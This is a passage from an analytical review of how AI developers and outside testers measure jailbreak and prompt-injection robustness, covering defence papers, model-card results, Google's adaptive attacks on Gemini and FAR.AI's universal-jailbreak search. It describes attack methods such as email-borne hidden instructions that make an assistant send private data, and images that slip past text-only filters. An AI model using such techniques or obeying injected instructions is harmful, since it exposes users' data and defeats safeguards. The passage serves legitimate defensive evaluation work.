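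*INSEP* (2026) reports that a much shorter attack can be enough. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, every defence was within 0.07 of the undefended model. The paper mainly concerns abliteration, an attack that disables a model's refusals by removing an internal direction associated with them. It leaves fine-tuning attacks out of its main evaluation, partly because they don't show clear differences between the defences.

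Researchers can't rank defences with an attack that breaks all of them, so they have a respectable reason to leave the strongest attacks out of a comparison. A reader who sees only the ranking may then conclude that the best defence is safe.

Some developers now test more thoroughly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, from June 2026, proposes PATCHER, a defence that trains a model against stronger simulated attacks. The paper tests PATCHER against four kinds of adaptive attack, including changes to the attacker's training settings and loss function. It reports that PATCHER makes it harder for an attacker to break a model by training for longer on the same data, a weakness that Zloczower and colleagues found in other defences.

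### Limits imposed from outside the model

Another approach assumes that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and restricts what the model can do. Database engineers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They largely solved it by fixing the structure of each query before adding the user's text, so that the text could never act as a command.

CaMeL applies the idea to agents. One model reads the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to use. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't change the program. Progent instead checks each action against rules for which tools the agent may use and how.

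Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent could plan its actions before reading anything hostile. They add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. For example, an agent can't plan everything in advance if the user asks it to follow the instructions in an email.

Published results for these systems are good, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the headline figures come from static benchmarks. Progent's developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Their own adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 4.2% of the time.

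Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar security tools, repeated the test with a small open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to persuade Progent's rule-making model that the malicious action was harmless succeeded even less often, at a rate of 2.6%.

The lower figure is a reason to distrust the attack, because an attacker who knows more should never do worse. Narisetty and colleagues think their gentler wording probably made the agent less likely to obey. They ran no optimisation attack, used eight user tasks in each of three areas, and got an attack success rate of 0% in one area even without a defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

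*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a way to bypass CaMeL in multi-agent systems. CaMeL treats tool output as untrusted, but when one agent sends a message to another, the second agent's planning model may directly read an instruction hidden in the message and act on it. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL and Progent, on more open-ended tasks and found that agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, and so completed much less work.

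Simple checks in ordinary software can work well when what they protect is precisely defined. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to extract secrets from models under nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But a program can check for a known secret much more easily than it can recognise dangerous advice.

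The evidence therefore favours external limits over defences that rely on the model's judgement, but nobody has yet attacked those limits as persistently as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve defences.

### When the test shows the defence too much

A stronger attack can't correct every misleading result. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that screen a model's input and found that some tests let the filter read text that no real attacker would send.

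When an attack on a model with a filter ends in a refusal, either the filter blocked the prompt or the model declined to answer. The two cases are easy to count separately because a block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. The team tested WildGuard, a text filter, on two open models. In the text tests, the attacks disguised a harmful request as a programming exercise or as formal logic. The table gives the results per 100 prompts.

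| What the filter read | Blocked by the filter | Refused by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised prompt, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last of the three tests gave WildGuard the original request, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell from between 25% and 48% to 1%. A deployed filter could never receive that request, because the attacker sends only the disguised version. A results table could still describe all three tests in the same words.

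The mistake can come from the evaluation code. The reference code that the team examined has only one field for the prompt, so it can't record both what the attacker sent and the benchmark's original request. The team found the same gap in four other released test programs. Even a careful researcher who reuses the code will repeat the error. For ECSO, a defence for models that read images, the largest measured benefit was a 63-point fall in the attack success rate. When the team gave ECSO only what an attacker would send, the benefit shrank to 3 points, which could be due to chance.

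The image test shows a real weakness as well as a measurement problem. In a separate experiment with 100 undisguised harmful requests, WildGuard blocked all of them when they were sent as text but none when they were sent as pictures of text, because it cannot read images. On Pixtral 12B, a model that often answers such requests, the image attack succeeded 60% of the time without a filter and about as often with either of two text-only filters. A filter that could read images cut the success rate to 2%.

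Zhang and colleagues don't claim that a system is unsafe whenever its filter does nothing, since the model may refuse harmful requests by itself. But a developer who credits those refusals to the filter may later use it with a more compliant model and lose the protection.

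## Which attacks developers report in model cards

Developers usually publish a model card, or system card, with a new model to report how they tested it and what its limits are. Unlike the academic papers, the cards and safety reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025 and 2026 mostly describe tests that use the company's own automated attackers or attacks collected by outside specialists. OpenAI has also retired older tests that its models had almost stopped failing. The newer tests have other weaknesses. Some use an attacker that the developer also used in training, some use prompts written to beat an earlier model, and outsiders can't repeat most of them. Reports from three large American companies also don't show what the rest of the industry does.

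### What the three companies test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two kinds of jailbreak test. One replays a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, wrote to break earlier GPT models. In the other, automated attackers talk to Astra over several turns and adapt to its answers. Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, and OpenAI plots the pass rate against n. For prompt injection, OpenAI used GPT-Red again, and the security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks from its own arena. None of these tests uses a named attack from an academic paper.

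Anthropic also combines adaptive attacks with an outside benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that read the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that adaptive prompt injections against coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on a benchmark that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

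The table also includes GPT-5.6 figures from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and Gemini figures from *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Two rows cover jailbreaks, and the rest cover prompt injection.

| Model | Attacks | Tries counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-Red | One | ASR 3.77% |
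| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-Red | One | ASR 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed set from Gray Swan's 2026 arenas | Up to 15 | ASR 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed jailbreaks written by attacker models | One per prompt | More refusals than earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra | Adaptive multi-turn jailbreaks | Up to n | Fewer failures than earlier models |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios | 1 and 100 | ASR 0.1% and "near-zero" |
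| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Adaptive attacks on coding agents | 200 per scenario | ASR 0.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | TAP, a 2023 attack, adapted to prompt injection | Best message from a search | ASR 53.6% and 94.6% |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the companies, because the attacks, the number of tries and the safeguards all differ. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the classifiers that screen requests in production, whereas Gray Swan attacked a version with safeguards on. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind attacked the core Gemini model without the guardrails that Google adds in its products.

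Testing without outside safeguards makes a model look worse than the finished product, but it can reveal a fault that the safeguards hide. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model with OpenAI's biological classifiers off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening. Every version with production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark.

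The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, can change evaluation results. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did better when its system prompt included the safety instructions used on claude.ai.

Some outside attackers get much longer access than a benchmark run needs. According to Penligent, a security vendor, four private red-team organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with their findings before launch. Penligent notes that OpenAI's response covers only the attacks it received and could reproduce, and that a related attack might still work.

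The largest gap in the Astra card is its description of the attacks. OpenAI says only that the multi-turn attackers came from internal red-teaming and differ from the attackers used in training, and it doesn't publish their prompts. Readers therefore have to trust OpenAI that these attackers are strong, whereas anyone can look up how GCG works.

### StrongREJECT and its replacement

OpenAI's cards show how successive models do on a fixed test, StrongREJECT, a 2024 academic jailbreak benchmark that uses common attacks from the literature. On its evaluations hub, a public page of test results, OpenAI scores the benchmark by goodness@0.1, which it defines as the model's safety against the 10% of techniques that work best on each prompt. If a tester tries 40 techniques on one request and four of them get an unsafe answer, the model was safe 90% of the time, but its goodness@0.1 for that request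 is zero. This is a demanding way to score old attacks because it measures safety against someone who already knows which ones to use.

By August 2025, the benchmark barely distinguished between OpenAI's models. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reported that GPT-5's results were comparable to those of o3 and the older GPT-4o. For GPT-5.2 in December 2025, OpenAI removed the examples on which all its models, including GPT-4o, were consistently safe, explaining that the set was otherwise "highly saturated".

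Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* cites OpenAI's model card, in which GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878 on the filtered set, lower than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the errors to the automatic grader and the rest to a real decline on some requests for illicit help.

Filtering lowers a score even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts, for a score of 98%. If the tester removes 850 prompts that every model passes, the same 20 failures now come from 150 prompts, and the score falls to 87%. The filtered test separates models better, but it contains no new attacks.

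By September 2026, the jailbreak section of OpenAI's cards no longer included StrongREJECT. The Astra card has the two newer kinds of test instead, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, has headings for multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection but none for StrongREJECT. OpenAI therefore replaced the benchmark within nine months of calling it saturated, while academic researchers still use AdvBench three years after its release.

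OpenAI also dropped two older prompt-injection tests, Connectors and Search and Function-Calling, because recent models had saturated them. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on Connectors fits that explanation. But Sol scored only 0.910 on function calling, according to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, and 0.962 on the GPT-Red test that OpenAI kept, so function calling seems to have been the harder of the two for Sol. Astra may have scored higher on function calling, but OpenAI doesn't give its score.

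The new fixed set of jailbreaks favours Astra because OpenAI's attackers wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI says it expects those models to score lower for this reason. If two equally robust models each failed on an unrelated 10% of all possible prompts, the first would score 0% and the second about 90% on a test made only of prompts that broke the first. A separate attacker that played no part in Astra's training wrote half of OpenAI's prompts, which helps to show whether the training works on unfamiliar attacks. This doesn't remove the bias, because that attacker also targeted older models. The multi-turn test is better evidence that Astra is more robust, because its attackers respond to whichever model they face.

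### One attempt or a hundred

The number of tries can change a result more than the choice of attack. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% for a hundred. A company could therefore accurately report 1% or 63% for the same model under the same attack, depending on the number of attempts it allows.

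Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are weaker than others. Suppose an attack always works in one of a benchmark's 100 scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and still 1% after a hundred. In general, if the attacker doesn't learn between attempts, putting the average single-attempt rate into the formula gives an upper limit on the average success rate after n attempts. This is because the curve of P(n) flattens as p rises, so concentrating the successes in a few weak scenarios lowers the average.

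The few successful attacks on Mythos Preview probably came from one or two weak scenarios. The single-attempt success rate of 0.1% would rise to 9.5% after 100 attempts if the attempts were independent, but *Prompt Injection Robustness* describes the actual result as still near zero.

Learning has the opposite effect, because each attempt can improve on the last. Shi and colleagues tested an especially crude form of learning on Gemini 2.0. They randomly changed the capitalization of a simple hidden instruction and dropped vowels from it, keeping whichever version worked best. After 100 steps, its success rate on conversations not used for tuning rose from 4% to 32%.

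An attacker can practice on a private account and send the victim only the finished message, so limiting attempts against one user doesn't limit the attack. Jailbreakers are more exposed, since they have to send their attempts to the developer's own system. OpenAI lists offline detection and disruption of threats among its safeguards, so it may stop a jailbreaker after a hundred failed attempts.

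A published attack success rate also needs a clear denominator. The 0.41% rate for Claude Fable 5 comes from a test with 200 attempts per scenario. This is an excellent result if it is the share of scenarios that failed at any point in those attempts. But if it is the share of single attempts that worked, 200 independent attempts would break a scenario 56% of the time.

### Testing with the attacker used in training

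OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and then tests them with it. In that test, indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

The improvement is smaller against Gray Swan's attacks. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated ASR fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The extra attempts don't fully explain the difference between the two tests. At Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker who learned nothing between attempts would succeed at most 3.1% of the time in 15 tries, well below Gray Swan's 8.5%. For Sol, the same calculation gives a limit of 44%, well above Gray Swan's 27.0%.

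One would expect this pattern if Astra had become especially good at resisting GPT-Red, much as R2D2 learned to resist GCG and then failed against a different kind of attack. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two tests use different scenarios and safeguards. An ASR of 8.5% is also far less severe than R2D2's failure. But the Gray Swan figure, which is 40 times the GPT-Red figure, is probably a better guide to how Astra would fare against an unfamiliar attacker.

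OpenAI avoided this problem in its jailbreak tests by excluding from training all the multi-turn attackers and the attacker that produced half of the fixed prompts.

### How Google tested Gemini's defences

Google's 2025 account of defending Gemini gives far more detail than a typical model card. In it, Shi and colleagues study an attack on an assistant that can read and write a user's email and calendar. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains hidden instructions to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know the passport number or anything in the earlier conversation, so a single message has to work in many conversations.

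The team measured success on 500 conversations that the attacker had not practised on. An attempt counted as a success only if Gemini called the right function with the private information in it. For each attack, the team reported the success rate of the best message the search produced.

Three automated attacks wrote the messages:

- Actor-Critic uses one model to write a message and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely Gemini was to comply.
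- Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that make compliance more likely.
- TAP sees only Gemini's answers, and builds a branching tree of rewritten messages as it does for jailbreaks.

The team considered GCG but dropped it because, in early trials, Beam Search was more efficient at finding messages that worked across different prompts. Developers rarely give a reason for abandoning a particular early attack. TAP, which also dates from 2023, stayed in the suite and was usually the strongest of the three.

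When TAP searches for jailbreaks, a judge scores how harmful each answer is, and the scores show whether the search is getting closer. A prompt injection either sends the passport number or doesn't, and the team found that a judge could not rank the failed attempts usefully. They replaced the judge with edit distance, which measures how much of Gemini's answer would have to change to match the function call the attacker wanted.

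Actor-Critic also had trouble finding a good signal. Its score was

score = average log-probability of the malicious call − average log-probability of a refusal

where both averages run over tokens. A high average can hide a first token that Gemini is very unlikely to produce, and without that token the call never starts. The score also penalises harmless differences, such as an extra space. According to Shi and colleagues, it didn't reliably predict whether an attack would work.

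The three attacks were effective against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. TAP succeeded more than 85% of the time in 10 of 12 scenarios, and in every scenario at least one of the three succeeded more than 70% of the time. Creating a highly successful message cost less than $10.

### Fixed and adapted attacks on eight defences

The team then added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time. Four of them change the prompt:

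- Examples: a description of prompt injection, with illustrations, placed before the untrusted text.
- Spotlighting: markers running through the untrusted text, with an instruction not to trust it.
- Paraphrasing: another model rewrites the untrusted text.
- Warning: an instruction after the untrusted text not to expose private information.

The other four defenses are meant to detect attacks. A perplexity filter flags improbable text, with a cut-off set so that it flags 1% of harmless text. In self-reflection, Gemini checks its own response. One separate classifier compares the response with the untrusted text, and another compares the response with the user's request.

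In the fixed test, the team replayed messages that the attacks had optimised against an undefended Gemini. In the adapted test, they reran the optimisation with the defence in place. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the fixed result first.

| Defence | Actor-Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 46 to 60 | 34 to 67 | 68 to 98 |
| Spotlighting | 18 to 82 | 13 to 65 | 75 to 82 |
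| Paraphrasing | 53 to 31 | 18 to 5 | 77 to 95 |
| Warning | 6 to 8 | 0 to 0 | 1 to 11 |
| Perplexity filter | 65 to 75 | 98 to 68 | 100 to 62 |
| Self-reflection | 44 to 55 | 21 to 66 | 18 to 26 |
| Classifier reading the untrusted text | 68 to 5 | 0 to 15 | 38 to 11 |
| Classifier reading the user's request | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 3 |

The adapted attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 cases. A fixed test can be very misleading, as it would have been for Spotlighting if a tester had replayed only Beam Search messages and reported an attack success rate of 13%. Replaying TAP's messages would have given 75%, close to the highest adapted result of 82%, so choosing a better fixed attack would have revealed almost as much about this defence as adapting one.

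In the other eight cases the adapted attack did worse, a sign that the search had gone wrong. Shi and colleagues suspect a problem like the obfuscated gradients of image defences. They recommend running both kinds of test, and the results for the classifier that reads the untrusted text show why. Adapted attacks succeeded against it at most 15% of the time, but messages written without any knowledge of it succeeded 68% of the time, so the higher figure describes its weakness.

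Chance may also have affected the results. TAP's success fell from 100% to 62% when the team reran the search with the perplexity filter, even though the filter should hardly hinder TAP, which writes ordinary sentences. If two runs of the search can differ that much by chance, differences of ten or twenty points in the table mean little.

The warning and the classifier that reads the user's request worked best. The attacker's text never reaches this classifier directly, so the attacker has little opportunity to fool it. The warning's drawback is that some users do want an assistant to send their passport number to a travel agent. The team tested all eight defences in only one scenario and thinks the warning and the classifiers may be too closely fitted to simple attacks that need only one extra function call.

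### Gemini 2.5 and the replayed attacks

Google also trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks. It used the three searches to produce successful attack messages, and another model to turn them into thousands of variations. It then ran Gemini with the warning in place, discarded any responses that still followed the attacker, and trained the new model on the rest. It also used reinforcement learning. Training included the email function but not the calendar function, so the calendar tests measure how well the resistance carried over to a new tool.

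The team first replayed old attacks on Gemini 2.5, using 1,799 prompts containing messages optimised against Gemini 2.0. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5, even though none of the five tools involved had appeared in training. The team then reran the searches for attack messages, this time against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the ASR in per cent for Gemini 2.0, followed by Gemini 2.5.

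| Scenario | TAP | Actor-Critic | Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 99.8 to 53.6 | 66.2 to 40.8 | 74.8 to 4.2 |
| Calendar | 100 to 94.6 | 96.8 to 59.6 | 98.6 to 0 |

Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the new searches. The replay's 18% is an average over many messages and tools, while the search's 94.6% is for the best message in one scenario, so the two aren't directly comparable. But even the email result for TAP is three times the replay figure. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks is designed much like this replay, which is a good reason to give more weight to OpenAI's multi-turn test.

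The team summarise the improvement as an average reduction of about 47%. This is the average fall in percentage points across the six comparisons, which were uneven. In the calendar scenario, TAP was almost as successful as before, while Beam Search, the attack most like GCG, failed completely. A developer who had tested the calendar function only with Beam Search could have reported an ASR of zero, even though an attacker can choose TAP.

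Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning had already held TAP to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this scenario came from the warning rather than the training. The team used the same three search methods for training and testing, and acknowledges that it can't tell how much the training protects against other methods.

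Better general abilities didn't reliably make models harder to attack. Shi and colleagues, who had tested successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. OpenAI's August 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 fit this finding, though the differences are small. TechRepublic reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, the flagship model; 3.32% on Terra, which is cheaper; and 2.94% on Luna, the fastest.

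### Reasons the companies state and reasons left to infer

The companies explain some of their choices. OpenAI says it filtered StrongREJECT and dropped the two prompt-injection tests because of saturation. It also says it replays old jailbreaks as regression testing against the attacks found in previous rounds.

Comparison with earlier models is another stated aim, but it doesn't require OpenAI to keep old tests, because OpenAI reruns its older models on each new one. It warns readers that scores from previous cards generally aren't comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change. An academic team would need working copies of other groups' defences to rerun older systems this way, so benchmark inertia is weaker inside a large company. Comparison is harder for outsiders, who can't run GPT-Red on a competitor's model. Gray Swan's benchmarks are the nearest thing to a common test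 for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the published figures are based on different numbers of attempts.

Shi and colleagues attribute language model research's frequent reliance on static attacks to cost and complexity. Their own results suggest that cost limits how broadly a developer can test more than whether it can run an adaptive attack at all. An attacker could break Gemini 2.0 for less than $10, but testing eight defences with three attacks each was expensive enough that the team did it in one scenario instead of twelve. Some of those attack searches took more than 100,000 queries.

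One reason Google DeepMind (2025) gives for automating attacks is that finding weaknesses by hand is slow and inefficient, especially when models change quickly. Release deadlines may also lead developers to run weaker tests. This is an inference, but the GPT-6.2 Astra timetable makes it plausible. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. Eleven days is plenty of time to replay a stored set of prompts on a new version, but not much for people to develop new attacks on it.

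Another inferred reason is that developers want to keep attacks that still work secret. Publishing the prompts would help attackers, but a developer could safely reveal how many attacks it ran, when they were written and how many attempts each one got. Google went further and published sample messages that its attacks produced.

The wish to look good probably also affects what developers report, but these documents contain more bad news than that motive alone would predict. Google published the 94.6% figure that undercut its own training method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November card, lists among the card's highlights that OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had worsened and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly, and adds that the adjustment only partly fixed the problem.

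## What outside testers find in the same deployed models

Developers choose the attacks in their own model cards, so comparing companies requires results from outside testers. In 2026 these testers found that flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI resisted known jailbreaks that easily broke models from other companies. But most outside tests also use known attacks that don't adapt to the model, so the failures they report are more informative than the passes.

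*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues working with the Berkeley research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates what it costs to find a reliable jailbreak. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often attacks from public contests succeed. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how models handle harmful and harmless requests. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, jointly examined one Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

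| Tester | Attack and budget | Safeguards tested | What counts as a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 1,500 combinations of known techniques per model | Those on the developer's own service | One combination works on at least 75% of requests in a domain |
| Gray Swan | Contest jailbreaks, scored per attempt | Those against chemical and biological misuse | One attempt succeeds |
| Artificial Analysis | Common jailbreak techniques | Those on the developer's service for closed models, but no safety classifiers for open ones | The model fails to refuse a harmful request |
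| UK and US institutes | Requests for help with cyberattacks | Moonshot's | The model helps |

### How FAR.AI searches for jailbreaks

FAR.AI tests for universal jailbreaks, prompts that an attacker can reuse for most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues built them from 67 simple techniques, most of which they adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques carry the harmful request, while others change its context, encode it or add a follow-up message. The techniques form more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, picked another 500.

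The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. In each domain, the test had three steps:

1. Try the combination on 8 requests, and keep it if at least 4 succeed.
2. Try it on 24 new requests, and keep it if at least 12 succeed.
3. Try it on all 72 requests, and count it as universal if at least 54 succeed.

The first step alone takes 240,000 attempts across four models. It should screen out few good jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing.

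The team tested the models in June and July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Skill in choosing old techniques made a large difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The expert used the same 67 techniques and didn't tailor the combinations to any model, so the gain didn't come from a newer algorithm or from adaptation.

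The gap between companies also existed in the previous generation of models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. The expert's combinations had revealed ten biological jailbreaks in Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 no longer had those, but in every other domain it had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### What the dollar figures mean

Unlike an attack success rate (ASR), an estimate of an attack's cost always reflects how many tries the attacker needs, but the estimate depends on assumptions about what the attacker does.

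The $58 and $278 figures are average costs per jailbreak, calculated by dividing the total spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search on Grok therefore cost about $3,650 for 63 jailbreaks. A real attacker may need only one, and some of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea.

Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tests each combination on 8 requests, checks the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes. In simplified notation,

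expected cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, N is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R starts at 1 and rises if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first check, one in 20 passes both checks, and R is 3. The expected cost is then about $53. If the attacker skips the first check and tries every combination on 103 requests, the expected cost rises to about $309.

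The table compares the estimates for the four domains in which the random search found universal jailbreaks. The search found none in biology for any model.

| Model | Average over all domains | Attacker who screens first, by domain | Attacker who doesn't screen, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–206 | $719–954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–581 | $1,900–6,200 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that both models broke for under $300. Gemini's average cost is below that, but its cost on the second measure is at least $300 in every domain. The announcement also calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, with an average cost of $24. On the second measure, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains at $206, perhaps because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-copies. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every assumption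 the team tried.

All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else the figures show only relative difficulty.

The $14,000 for the two models in which testers found no universal jailbreak is a minimum. If 1,000 random combinations produce no success, the true share of universal jailbreaks is probably below 0.3%, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues calculate that this would cost at least $14,200. Testing twice as many combinations without success would roughly double the minimum, even though the model would be no safer. The figure is the same for both models in all five domains, so it can't show which is more robust. It also applies only to attackers who search at random, and an attacker with a better method might pay much less.

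### A high bar and a judge that misses successes

The 75% threshold doesn't count partial failures. If every combination worked on 70% of the requests, a model would count as having no universal jailbreaks, even though an attacker could get most of what they asked for.

The judge makes the bar even harder to reach. GPT-5.4 mini rated each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and an answer counted as a jailbreak only if it passed all three tests. The team compared these verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. At those rates, a jailbreak that works 95% of the time would score about 73% on average and usually miss the bar.

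In biology, the judge missed a third of real jailbreaks, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67% on average. The lack of universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence that their biological safeguards are better than their other safeguards. The 67% estimate may be too low, because the judge probably misses vague answers more often than the detailed ones that a strong jailbreak produces. Ten biological jailbreaks did count as universal on Grok 4.3.

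Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors don't affect the comparison between models, and this seems right for the top two. After a second review, the human labellers found no jailbreaks in 100 randomly chosen answers each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. These are earlier models than the two on the leaderboard, but the judge was not missing large numbers of jailbreaks on them.

### Why the leaderboard leaves out GCG

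The leaderboard uses only static attacks. Timm and colleagues exclude any method that searches repeatedly against the target, such as GCG or the newer black-box search Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They say such searches are practical for a handful of prompts but not for a test of this size.

They also say these searches can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The test is therefore least informative about the two models that did best. FAR.AI calls the test a minimal standard and says meeting it doesn't guarantee security.

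Cost is a good reason to limit adaptive attacks, but a weaker reason to skip them entirely. FAR.AI already saves money by testing only promising combinations on the full set of requests, and it could similarly run adaptive attacks only on models that survive the static ones.

### Attacks from public contests

Gray Swan, which also supplied attacks for OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports, pays people to find new ones. It has held 19 public contests since September 2024 and awarded more than $1 million in prizes. Its researchers test new models with the resulting attacks and keep the benchmark items private so that developers can't train on them.

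The tracker includes some of the newest models. The table gives the percentage chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Real attackers rarely stop after one attempt. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of working, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. In Gray Swan's contest, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, but 1,179 people broke a model at least once.

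These rates are consistent with FAR.AI's results for earlier OpenAI models. Gray Swan counts every successful attempt, while FAR.AI counts only prompts that work on most requests. A model can give a harmful answer 3% of the time and still have no universal jailbreak. Gray Swan's measure is more relevant to an attacker who needs one answer, and FAR.AI's is more relevant to one who needs help through every step of a long project.

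Contests produce more varied attacks than a list copied from old papers, but the attacks still become outdated and, like OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, may favour newer models. Frequent contests reduce this problem. The latest ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

### How demanding is the Artificial Analysis index?

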